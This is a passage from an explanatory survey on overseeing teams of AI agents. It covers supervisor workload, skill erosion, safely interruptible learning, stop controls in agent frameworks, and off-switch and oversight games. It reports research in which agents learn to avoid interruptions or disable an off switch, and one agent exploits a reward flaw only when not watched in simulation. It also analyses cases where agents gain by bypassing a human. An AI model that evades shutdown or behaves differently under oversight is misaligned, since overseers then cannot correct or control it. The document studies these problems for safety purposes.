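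But someone, or some piece of software, still has to sort the 59,049 states into those three classes. This is easy if one agent going off course requires a pause whatever the other nine are doing, because the software can check the agents one by one. It is harder when a combination of agents causes the problem. A buyer that prefers small orders and a checker that reads small orders quickly may each be harmless alone, but together they let split orders through. With three modes per agent, the 45 pairs among ten agents have 405 combinations of modes, and the groups of three have 3,240. Whoever designs the manager's display has to decide beforehand which of these matter, and the manager may never see a problem that the designer didn't anticipate.

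Hunt and colleagues report that heatmaps and other aggregate views of a robot swarm can reduce an operator's workload, but that operators often still need access to individual robots to diagnose a fault.

### What people do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise a single agent over time. It covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%.

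Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users around 9%, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. On that reading, these users moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

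That is plausible, but the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users are more vigilant. Anthropic acknowledges that they may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. Someone who has turned off approvals also has few ways other than interrupting to correct the agent while it works. Many interruptions aren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude attributed 32% to missing technical context or corrections and 17% to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns, but the number of turns that needed correcting is unknown.

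Claude also stops to ask questions, more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval made up 11%. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be asking at the wrong moments, and training agents to choose those moments is a separate problem. Good questions would still save a lot of time for someone supervising six agents, who could wait for an agent to ask instead of checking each one in turn.

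In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, humans had some form of involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and both figures are probably too high. People appear to supervise least closely where the work is hardest to judge, although approving each step is also least practical there.

Whether a user can step in depends on the product as well as the person. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, which operate a web browser, give the user no way to take part while a task is running. Most agents in the index let users stop them, but some lack fine-grained controls. The user also has to be watching. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, one user asked for a change to a project's README file and saw the agent start running installation commands instead. The user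 interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Someone watching five other agents might have seen those commands only after they had run.

### Delegating the supervision

Some people avoid watching every agent by putting another agent in charge. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a manager agent that hands out work to helpers, checks their output continuously and brings the person only the decisions that a human must make. He suggests that people with this kind of setup may already be running hundreds or thousands of agents, though this is a practitioner's impression and not a count. By the fan-out formula, one person whose agents each need 4 minutes of attention can run 100 of them only if each works well alone for 396 minutes, or more than six and a half hours. In practice, the manager agent therefore has to do most of the supervising.

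It also chooses which decisions reach the person and how to present them. This matters because people tend to follow an agent's recommendation. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, an analyst's own preference would match the agent's only by chance.

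The analysts weren't necessarily wrong to follow the agent, since such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer. Each analyst worked with only one agent, but they were experts working on the analysis themselves. Someone who hears from 100 agents only through a manager agent's summaries has less basis for an independent view, so there is little reason to expect her to depart from the manager's recommendations more often than they did.

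### Losing track and losing skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline. The operator is then least prepared to step in when it matters most, because the system handles the easy cases that once gave them practice and leaves them the rare and difficult ones.

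A manager supervising many agents can lose both situation awareness and skill. Situation awareness means perceiving and understanding what is currently going on around the system. She can lose it in an hour away from her screen and get it back by reading the record, if the record is good enough. Skill takes much longer to lose and to rebuild. A manager who hasn't negotiated with a supplier for two years may understand every line of the buyer's log and still not notice that the price is poor. Approval fatigue is a separate problem, which a night's rest may cure.

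Lost awareness also reduces fan-out. Suppose better agents can work alone for 116 minutes and still need only 4 minutes of attention. By the formula, the manager can then supervise 30 of them, returning to each one every two hours. But after attending to the other 29, she may need 12 minutes to work out what this one has been doing. At that interaction time, she can manage only ten. Olsen and Goodrich expect this kind of effect because a person who runs more robots has to remember more about their states, which makes each interaction take more effort.

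The evidence that working with agents erodes overseers' skills is suggestive but indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which made even simple faults hard to find and fix. They also cite experienced programmers who relied too much on an agent when working in a language new to them, and warn that beginners may never acquire the skills they would need to take over. In another study they cite, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, but this does not show that they became worse at catching an agent's errors. Testing the same overseers without their agents several times over a year or two would provide more direct evidence.

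Critics object that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how much to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. Their case is stronger where it relies on older automation research, which found the same problem in people who had good reason to stay alert.

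### Keeping the overseer able to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers design the software to support the overseer's thinking and that deployers organise her work so that she keeps her skills. Several of these remedies would suit the purchasing firm, though with trade-offs.

| Remedy | In the purchasing firm | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a view first | The manager notes what she would do before she sees the agents' proposal | A few minutes for each decision |
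| Review in batches | She reviews a finished group of related orders together | She may find a bad order later |
| Practise without the agents | She does the purchasing herself one day a month | Slower work that day |
| Rotate and take breaks | Two managers take turns at watching | A second trained person |
| Separate the roles | Someone with no stake in full shelves oversees the orders | Another salary |

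Mitchell and colleagues also want firms to measure the quality of oversight. Warning signs include reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, fewer disagreements with the agents as the work gets more complex, and an overseer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. If an overseer misses planted errors, the firm can give her a break, a different task or retraining. The researchers acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A manager judged on review time, for example, can leave an order open on her screen while she does something else.

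The proposals draw on research into human attention and automation. Mitchell and colleagues want firms to combine the proposals but have not tested the combination on people who oversee agents. Overseers may also dislike the resulting systems, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

Most of the remedies also reduce the number of agents one person can watch. If noting her own view first adds 2 minutes to each 4-minute interaction, the manager's fan-out drops from six to just over four. A firm that uses such a remedy has to give her fewer agents or accept that some will go unattended for too long. To choose the number, it could plant errors while she supervises four agents and again while she supervises six, then compare the share she catches each time. That would be a better guide to her capacity than the formula.

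## Stopping agents that learn from being stopped

The purchasing firm has a command that halts all three agents, and it can test that command in an afternoon. Finding out what the agents learn from each halt is much harder. Suppose the manager often halts the buyer when she sees a large order in the morning. If the buyer learns from its results as it works, it may start placing large orders at night. The command would still work, but she would usually be asleep when she needed to use it.

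An interruption is a human override that replaces an agent's chosen action, and a stop is the most familiar kind. An agent is safely interruptible if it learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. This definition doesn't cover whether interruptions take effect, so a safely interruptible agent may still have a broken stop button.

### One agent

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Sorting earns it a reward of 0.6, and carrying a box in earns 1 because that job matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and takes it indoors, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time spent walking, a trip outside is then worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort, even though the operator only meant to keep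 it dry.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat the interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of a part of its task. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, the policy it actually follows in state $s$ is

$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $I(s)$ is the chance that something calls for an interruption, such as a person pressing the button. The interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ might be to stand still, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent complies at step $t$. A learning method is safely interruptible if, whatever the pattern of interruptions, the agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, so that its own policy ends up as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task.

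Q-learning has this property under the usual conditions, but a similar method called Sarsa does not. Both keep their estimates $Q(s, a)$ in a table. After an action brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, each method moves its estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}}).$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, which during an interruption is the one the human imposed.

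Orseau and Armstrong's proof uses an agent that can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, or move to another state and earn 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. If people interrupt the agent at least half the time in the second state, and it loses that step's reward each time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid that state. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by having the update during an interruption use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed one. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) suggests a more elaborate method, which moves the interrupted agent into a simulated world where it appears to go on earning reward.

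The proof also requires the agent to keep exploring. If a person shut the robot down every time it stepped outside, it would never learn what carrying a box is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions while it learns, and raise $\theta_t$, the probability that it obeys, towards 1 over time. One of their schedules is $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$, where $c'$ is at most 1. With $c' = 1$, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. With a smaller $c'$, it ignores fewer but explores more slowly. This schedule covers the worst case, in which the operator interrupts at every opportunity. If people interrupt only occasionally, the agent can explore between interruptions and obey all of them.

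### Ignoring the override and ignoring its reason

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, attributed the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning to the policy each one learns about. Sarsa learns the value of the policy it is following, while Q-learning can follow one policy and learn about another. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed that this explanation doesn't hold in general, since the repaired Sarsa also learns about its own policy and yet ignores overrides. Whether a method ignores overrides depends on the quantity it estimates. They also proved that Q-learning ignores any kind of override, as long as it still tries every action in every state again and again.

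In their version of an off-switch test, Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa did not learn to disable the switch, but ordinary Sarsa did. So did an evolution strategy, a method that tries variations of a whole policy and favours those with the highest total reward.

In another experiment, Langlois and Everitt gave agents a task whose reward had an exploitable flaw. In the real environment, doing the task as intended earned 2 and exploiting the flaw earned 3. Before letting an agent act there, a supervisor ran its policy in a simulation. If the agent exploited the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborted the real run, with a penalty of 3. In each of 100 training runs, the Q-learning agent tried to exploit the flaw in both environments, and the supervisor caught it. The evolution strategy produced an agent that did the task as intended in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real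 environment. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable, because the overseer can see from its failures that the reward is wrong.

But the Q-learning agent also never improved. It ignored the supervisor's reasons along with the override. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward already describes the task correctly, so the agent has nothing to learn from an interruption. In the purchasing firm, the manager may halt an order because of reports that the supplier uses forced labour, which the buyer's reward doesn't account for. A safely interruptible buyer will propose the same supplier next week, so the manager has to correct the reward or the purchasing rules as well as stop the order.

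Human feedback can give an agent a reason not to avoid interruption. In *Parenting* (2019), an agent learned from a person's choices between clips of its behaviour, and the person never preferred a clip in which the agent avoided interruption. After 50 such choices, the agent did not use a button that disabled interruptions in any of 100 trials. This result depends on the person recognising the avoidance, which is easier with a purple button on a small grid than with an order placed at night.

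### Adam, Bob and the narrow road

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows how a second learner complicates interruption. In its example, Adam and Bob each ride in a self-driving car on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in front. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Without human intervention, they learn to drive fast and keep a safe distance.

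Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't do this when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Suppose Bob's car scores 10 for a trip without braking, loses 3 when Adam brakes and loses 1 for following too closely. It then scores 7 at a safe distance and 9 when it follows too closely, so it learns to tailgate.

One day there is snow on the road and Adam's car is going too fast for the bends. His brake works perfectly, but he is afraid to use it. The override would pass any test, but it no longer serves its purpose of letting him respond to a danger the designers didn't foresee.

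Nobody interrupted Bob's car, but it learned from Adam's interruptions because they changed the traffic around it. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that giving each car a method that is safely interruptible for one agent would not solve this. Q-learning ignores overrides of the agent's own actions, but it cannot distinguish another agent's overrides from the rest of its surroundings.

### A definition for several learners

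Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares what an agent learns with the best policy for its task. In a Markov game, the best policy shifts whenever the other agents change theirs, and learning often fails to settle on any equilibrium. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement on the final policy. Their "dynamic safe interruptibility" concerns each step of learning and has two conditions.

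The agents must continue to try every action in every state without end, even as their probability of obeying an interruption rises towards 1. This ensures that interruptions don't prevent exploration. In addition, interruptions must not change what an agent learns from a given experience. If $Q_t^{(i)}$ is agent $i$'s table of estimates at step $t$, this means that

$$\Pr\big(Q_{t+1}^{(i)} = Q \mid Q_t^{(1)}, \dots, Q_t^{(m)}, s_t, a_t, \theta\big) = \Pr\big(Q_{t+1}^{(i)} = Q \mid Q_t^{(1)}, \dots, Q_t^{(m)}, s_t, a_t\big).$$

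The interruption rate $\theta$ does not affect agent $i$'s next estimates, given all the agents' current estimates, the state and the action. It may still affect how often each experience occurs.

Much depends on what the agent records as the action $a_t$. A "joint action learner" records what every agent did, while an "independent learner" records only its own action. The buyer in the purchasing team would be a joint action learner if its table had separate entries for "I ordered and the checker approved" and "I ordered and the checker refused". It would be an independent learner if it had a single entry for "I ordered".

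### When the condition holds

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint action learners satisfy the definition if they explore enough and use a neutral learning rule. A rule is neutral if, given the state, the joint action and the estimates, neither the update nor the recorded experience depends on the interruption rate. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't, because its records include the next action. The result holds because joint action learners observe everyone's actions. Given those actions, the rules of the game determine the reward and the next state, whether an agent chose its action or a human imposed it.

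The number of entries a joint action learner must store grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten agents and five actions each, it needs 9,765,625 entries for every state, while an independent learner needs five. The theorem also doesn't cover how agents turn their estimates into choices. Suppose Bob's car records both cars' actions but predicts Adam's next move from how often he has braked. Adam's interruptions then affect how Bob's car drives, because they change its prediction, even though they haven't distorted its estimates. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that the definition would have to extend to everything the policy depends on.

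Independent learners fail the condition even with Q-learning. The proof uses two agents, $a$ and $b$, that each choose 0 or 1. Both receive a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Interrupting $a$ forces it to choose 0, and interrupting $b$ forces it to choose 1. At each step, each agent has the same probability $\theta$ of being interrupted. Agent $b$'s estimates currently favour 1, but it explores with probability $\varepsilon$, picking 0 half the time when it does.

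When $a$ chooses 0, it earns a reward only if $b$ also chooses 0. For that to happen, nobody must interrupt $b$, it must be exploring, and it must happen to pick 0:

$$\Pr(\text{reward} \mid a \text{ chooses } 0) = (1 - \theta) \times \varepsilon \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1 - \theta).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the chance is 0.1 without interruptions and 0.01 when interruptions reach 90%. Agent $a$ sees the same state and makes the same choice in both cases but learns something different.

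Choosing 0 is a poor choice for $a$ in either case, because $b$ prefers 1. The distortion can also reverse which choice looks better. Suppose $b$ prefers 0 instead. When nobody interrupts, $a$ earns a reward for choosing 0 with probability 0.9. At an interruption rate of 90%, that probability falls to 0.09, while choosing 1 earns a reward with probability 0.91. Agent $a$ would learn to match the action that humans impose on $b$, and would usually fail to match $b$ once the interruptions ended.

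To fix this, El Mhamdi and colleagues signal to the agents after each step whether any of them was interrupted, without needing to identify which one. Independent learners also satisfy the definition if they discard every step with an interruption and learn from the rest with a neutral rule. In the original game, where $b$ prefers 1, this restores the chance of reward to 0.1, though it may leave few steps to learn from.

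| Interruption rate for each agent | Chance of reward for choosing 0, all steps | Same chance, interrupted steps discarded | Steps left to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1% |

Large teams lose data even when each agent is rarely interrupted. If each of 100 agents is independently interrupted in 1% of steps, only about 37% of steps have no interruptions.

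Discarding data can also introduce bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warn. Suppose one supplier fails to deliver one order in ten, and the manager halts the team whenever a delivery fails. If the software labels those steps as interrupted and drops them, the buyer learns that this supplier never fails. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that interruptions don't depend on how the step turns out. Their theorem covers a manager who halts the team before an order goes out, but not one who halts it in response to the result and has the software drop that step.

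### How far the theorems reach

The theorems assume that every agent sees the full state, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that each agent stores its estimates in a table. The signal about interruptions also has to be reliable. In the matching game at a 90% interruption rate, someone overrides at least one agent in 99% of steps. If the signal missed one in ten of those, about nine in ten of the steps the agents kept would be interrupted ones. At lower interruption rates, that share would be much smaller.

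Interruptions may still favour one equilibrium over another, because they change how often the agents visit each situation. If overrides keep leading both agents to choose 1, the agents get more practice at that choice and may settle on it, even though choosing 0 together is just as stable. The definition also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since two cars that would have learned to drive dangerously without interruptions may still learn to do so with them.

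Few researchers have extended this theory to the systems that firms now use, and no published proof appears to extend the multi-agent results to neural networks or language models. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work and warned that a network may fit too closely to the situations that interruptions lead to. Unlike a table, a network changes its estimates for many situations at once, so an update in one situation can affect what it does in another. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, which developers commonly use to train language-model agents, can be safely interruptible.

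One of the few experiments with neural networks is in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a network to steer one simulated aircraft past ten others while an outside controller sometimes took over. The network had a memory that it updated at every step. The researchers left the overridden steps out of the part of the training update that reinforces chosen actions, which resembles discarding interrupted steps.

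Interruptions could still lead to collisions. Each test compared two flights with the same starting conditions, one with an override and one without. In 15% of pairs, only the interrupted flight ended in a collision after the network regained control. When the network also received its own last proposal and a flag showing whether an override had replaced it, the figure dropped to between 4% and 6%. Wiping the network's memory after the override made collisions more common, because that also erased its information about the traffic. One long override did more harm than several short ones of the same total length.

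Conrad and colleagues studied how well an agent resumes its work after an interruption, not whether it learns to avoid interruptions, so their experiment doesn't extend the theorems. It used a simplified two-dimensional simulation, and only one person took part in the test with human overrides. But it shows a problem that discarding training data doesn't solve. A language-model buyer might store a note that the manager halts large orders on Mondays. Removing Monday's steps from the training data would leave the note in place, and the buyer could use it to order on Tuesdays instead. Deleting the note might leave the buyer unable to tell why an order is half finished.

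Other researchers instead train agents to be indifferent to how long they run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose reward encourages an agent to choose at random among runs of different lengths while doing its task well within each. Their agents came close to the ideal on both counts, but the experiments used small grid worlds with one agent. For language models, researchers have tests but no guarantees. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns recorded runs into shutdown tests, and *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupts web agents with new instructions partway through a task. These tests can reveal resistance or confusion in the cases they cover, but not what an agent will learn from a year of interruptions.

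### Stopping halfway through linked actions

A team of software agents can be harder to stop than a robot with one motor, because the team can have several actions under way at once. El Mhamdi and colleagues remark that installing a kill switch is "no technical challenge", but that may only be true of the robot. Suppose the purchasing team is changing its supplier of screws. One branch of the software asks the manager to approve the new contract while another cancels the old one. She reads the request for ten minutes and refuses it, but by then the cancellation has gone out and the firm has no supplier.

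Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks for this kind of failure. The tests used small programs without a language model, so that any failure came from the framework itself.

| Control | What a manager would expect | What Khan found |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | None of the run's controlled actions takes effect while it waits | A parallel action went ahead in all five frameworks that offer approval before an action |
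| Refusal | The refused action doesn't happen | It may have happened before she decided |
| Resume | Nothing happens twice | LangGraph, in both its Python and JavaScript versions, repeated actions from before the pause |
| Cancel | Nothing more happens | Some actions already under way still took effect |
| Time limit | Nothing happens after the deadline | Some late actions took effect, though one framework refused to put a limit on an action it couldn't cancel |

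In tests with live language models, an action went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. That figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. On more natural tasks from an existing benchmark, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault had no effect. Khan is an independent researcher and the paper is a preprint, but he published the test programs, which others can run without paying for a model.

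His repair is a separate program that every action with outside effects must pass through. It holds all such actions during a pause and rejects any that arrive after a cancellation. In his tests it blocked every failure he had measured, provided no action could reach the outside world by another path. The approval gate depends on the same coverage premise. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to tasks that a user revises mid-run. Its system first withdraws the old run's permission to publish anything and then shuts down the remaining work, so that leftover output can't take effect during the shutdown.

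Even a stop that takes effect everywhere at once can leave the firm's work half finished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines interruptibility to include reversing an agent's actions, as well as pausing, redirecting and stopping the agent. It assigns responsibility for undoing the agents' effects, when necessary, to whoever controls the environment in which they run. An established technique for this is the saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adapts for AI agents. Designers break a long transaction into steps and give each step an action that undoes it. If the manager halts the change of supplier after the old contract has been cancelled, the software sends the old supplier a request to reinstate it.

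The old supplier may refuse to reinstate the contract or ask for a higher price. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) accepts that some effects can't be undone and that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with others running at the same time. If the planner has already scheduled production around the new screws, reinstating the old contract creates a new problem. For many systems, it is more realistic to aim for an acceptable state than to restore the original one.

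The order of the steps therefore matters, and safe interruptibility can cost the firm money. Signing the new contract before cancelling the old one might cost €50 for the days when both run. Cancelling first avoids this, but a halt between the two steps would cost the firm €5,000 in lost production. If a halt comes at that point 2% of the time, cancelling first costs €100 on average, so the firm should sign first. A safely interruptible buyer learns as if no halt will ever come, so it learns to cancel first.

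Orseau and Armstrong noticed a related difficulty with stops scheduled in advance, such as a nightly shutdown. The agent should prepare its unfinished tasks for the stop without resisting it, and they say this "may require a completely different solution". Until someone finds one, the firm can fix the order of steps in its software, so that the buyer can't cancel a contract before its replacement is in force.

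## Agents that decide when to ask a human

A safely interruptible buyer doesn't learn from the manager's reasons for halting an order. Other researchers study an agent that treats her decision as evidence of what she wants, and work out when it does better by letting her decide.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a single decision by a robot that a human can switch off. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to maximise her utility. It can act without consulting her, which yields $U$, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

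Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she allows an action of value $U$. Compared with its best alternative, the robot gains the following by waiting:

$$G = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

A rational human allows the action exactly when its value to them, $U$, is at least 0. Waiting for the human's decision therefore keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones, so the gain from waiting, $G$, is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

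Suppose the buyer gives an order a 60% chance of being worth €100 to the firm and a 40% chance of costing it €100. Placing the order at once is worth €20 on average. Waiting for a manager who always judges correctly is worth €60 on average, so asking adds €40.

This result depends on both the buyer's uncertainty and the manager's good judgement. If she misjudges any order with probability $e$, waiting is worth $60 - 100e$ euros, and the buyer should ask only if she errs less than 40% of the time. If the buyer is 95% sure that the order is good, acting is worth €90 and waiting is worth $95 - 100e$ euros, so the buyer should ask only if she errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for a robot with no uncertainty only if the human is perfectly rational. Their example of a less rational human is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving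 car, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

An inattentive adult can have the same effect. Suppose the manager refuses 14% of bad orders, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, and 3% of good ones. The unsure buyer still gains €3.80 by asking her, but the confident buyer would lose about €2 by asking, so it should order without asking.

Developers can't solve this by making agents as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence. A more uncertain robot is easier to correct but worse at choosing what to propose. They also note that the robot's only source of information in their game is the human's decision. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

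*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that, for several models of an imperfect human, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything that matters about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that an agent can do better by bypassing the human, even when the human is perfectly rational and shares the agent's goals.

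In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works on just one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Her system | Value of running code for version 1.0 | Value of running code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
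| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for the human's decision, she does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to allow it on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This gives an average value of 1 over the four cases. If the agent instead runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, the average rises to 7/4. Always waiting is therefore not the best policy, even though the agent has no goal of its own and the human makes no mistakes.

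If the agent tells her which code it has, she would allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. But they also show that partial communication, or giving the human more information, can make the agent defer less. A buyer that sends the manager a one-line summary isn't necessarily more likely to wait for her answer than one that sends nothing.

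Deference also depends on how the developer models the human. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programming errors in the range of rewards an agent considers can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about obeys less than it should. A buying agent with no concept of forced labour would be in this position, since it could only interpret a human's refusal as a mistake about price or quality. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain it would learn people's actual preferences.

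### Play or ask, trust or oversee

In William Overman and Mohsen Bayati's *The Oversight Game*, the agent uses the rewards and penalties that follow its choices to learn when to ask a human. It doesn't have to be uncertain about what people want.

The setup starts with a trained agent whose policy $\sigma$ stays fixed. At each step, $\sigma$ proposes an action, and an added layer of software chooses to *play* (carry out the action alone) or to *ask*. At the same time, the human chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*, and neither sees the other's choice first.

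| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
| Agent asks | The proposed action runs | The human can keep it, replace it or shut the system down |

The human can change what happens only if the agent asks and she is overseeing. The off-switch game is the special case in which there is a single decision, the human always oversees, and she can only allow the action or shut the agent down.

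The agent and the human are the two players of a Markov game. $V_s^A$ and $V_s^H$ are the expected total discounted rewards of the agent and the human, respectively, from state $s$ onwards. Both values depend on both players' policies, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_H$.

### Potential games and the burden of being asked

A Markov potential game is a Markov game in which one function, the potential $\Phi$, tracks every player's incentives. Suppose player $i$ alone changes policy, which turns the players' combined policies $\pi$ into $\pi'$. That player's value then changes by exactly as much as the potential:

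$$V_s^i(\pi') - V_s^i(\pi) = \Phi_s(\pi') - \Phi_s(\pi).$$

It follows that each player's value is the potential plus a remainder $D$ that the player's own policy can't affect:

$$V_s^A = \Phi_s(\pi_A, \pi_H) + D_s^A(\pi_H), \qquad V_s^H = \Phi_s(\pi_A, \pi_H) + D_s^H(\pi_A).$$

The simplest case is a team game, in which both players receive the same reward. The potential is then their common value, and both remainders are zero. Another advantage of potential games is that, with suitable learning methods, players approach a Nash equilibrium by each improving their own policy, without central coordination.

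The human's remainder $D_s^H$ can still change when the agent changes its policy, so the proof needs one more assumption. Let $\pi_A^{\text{play}}$ and $\pi_A^{\text{ask}}$ be two policies for the agent that differ only in state $s$, where one plays and the other asks. The ask-burden assumption is that, for every state,

$$D_s^H(\pi_A^{\text{play}}) \ge D_s^H(\pi_A^{\text{ask}}).$$

The condition is that being asked gives the human no private benefit beyond what the potential includes. This is plausible for a busy manager who dislikes prompts. It is less plausible if answering questions keeps her in practice, which is a benefit the buyer's reward doesn't include.

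### Why acting alone can't hurt the human

Overman and Bayati's main theorem is that, under these two conditions, if the agent does at least as well by playing in state $s$ as by asking, the human also does at least as well when the agent plays. The proof compares playing with asking while the human's policy stays the same. The symbol $\Delta$ denotes a quantity's value when the agent plays minus its value when the agent asks.

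1. The agent's remainder depends only on the human's policy, which hasn't changed. Therefore $\Delta V_s^A = \Delta \Phi_s$.
2. The agent does at least as well by playing, so $\Delta V_s^A \ge 0$, and hence $\Delta \Phi_s \ge 0$.
3. For the human, $\Delta V_s^H = \Delta \Phi_s + \Delta D_s^H$. The first term is at least 0 by step 2 and the second by the ask-burden assumption, so $\Delta V_s^H \ge 0$.

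Suppose the potential rises by 2 when the buyer stops asking, but the manager loses practice worth 10 to her. Then the assumption fails, and she ends up 8 worse off.

The theorem follows almost immediately in a team game, because the two players have the same value and can't disagree about whether it went up. Overman and Bayati also describe an arrangement without shared rewards, in which the human can only allow an action or shut the system down. They assume here that the human values going ahead with each proposed action at least as highly as the agent does. This nearly assumes the conclusion, since she would then welcome anything the agent had reason to do.

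A second theorem extends the result to a series of switches from asking to playing, each of which benefits the agent. The human's policy has to stay fixed throughout, so the theorem doesn't cover a manager who watches less closely as the buyer asks less often.

### The least oversight that keeps the system safe

The theorem about playing and asking doesn't rule out unsafe actions. To rule them out, Overman and Bayati give both players the same reward, which falls by $\lambda$ for each unsafe action, $c_{\text{ask}}$ for each question, and $c_{\text{over}}$ for each step at which the human oversees. They call a pair of policies safe from a given starting state if it has zero probability of ever carrying out an unsafe action.

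If at least one safe pair exists, they pick the one with the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing. This pair is stable in the sense that neither player can raise the shared reward by switching alone to another policy that keeps the system safe. The penalty never applies to safe pairs, so a higher reward would require a lower cost, and the chosen pair already has the lowest cost of any safe pair.

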